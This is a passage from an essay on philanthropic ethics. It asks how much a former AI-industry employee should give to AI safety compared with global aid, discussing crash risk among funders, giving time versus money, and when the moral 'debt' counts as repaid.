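Leaving the funding to other donors would be risky, because much of their money depends on the same few AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and mentioned an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the field's main funders, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A contributor who has sold her shares could hold back some of the money she owes for a crash, when other donors would have less to give. But another of Chen's respondents suggested that safety money may do less good if AI has stalled, and if no crash comes, her delay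 will have left people in danger for longer.

### Time and skill

If money becomes plentiful, the former employee's time may be worth more to safety groups than her donation. Hazem cites figures from MATS suggesting that applications to its training programme are growing by 80% a year, while the number of people doing safety research is growing by only 25%.

Hazem's figure of $5 million a year compares a researcher with donations to GiveWell, not with donations to safety, so it doesn't show that she should give her time instead of her money. If *r* is 50, $5 million given to aid does as much good as $100,000 given to safety, which is what it costs to employ the researcher.

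A better reason for her to give time is that her time is harder to replace than her money. Another donor may pay for a research project she turns down, but perhaps no other witness will testify about how her old company decided its models were safe.

But owing $300,000 doesn't commit her to a new career. If a year of her unpaid work would remove as much danger as $600,000 in grants, she could settle the debt in six months. She might have good reasons to continue after that, but anyone with her skills would have the same reasons. Someone who was good at scaling up models may also be poor at safety research or at talking to legislators, in which case she should donate the money instead.

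### After the debt is paid

Once she has paid *D*, the extra weight disappears, and she should fund safety only if *r* is above 1. At *r* = 0.5, she gives the first $300,000 to safety and any further money to aid, even though the dangers of AI haven't changed. Mortgages work similarly. Borrowers stop paying once they have repaid the loan, even though another payment would benefit the bank as much as the last one did.

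In practice, she doesn't know what *D* is, and on the assumptions used earlier it could be anything from $900 to $45 million. If *w* is 3 and *r* is 0.5, she should keep giving to safety as long as she thinks it more likely than not that she still owes something. If *r* is 0.9, she should continue until she is about 94% sure that she has paid, because an unnecessary dollar to safety then does almost as much good as a dollar to aid. A chatbot customer who would otherwise spend the money on himself can give more generously, because overpaying wouldn't divert money from aid that saves lives.

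An engineer who still works on making models more powerful can clear her debt only temporarily, because her work keeps adding to it. Under the middle assumptions, it adds $100,000 a year, and she has to pay that much each year before she can rank causes as the doctor does.
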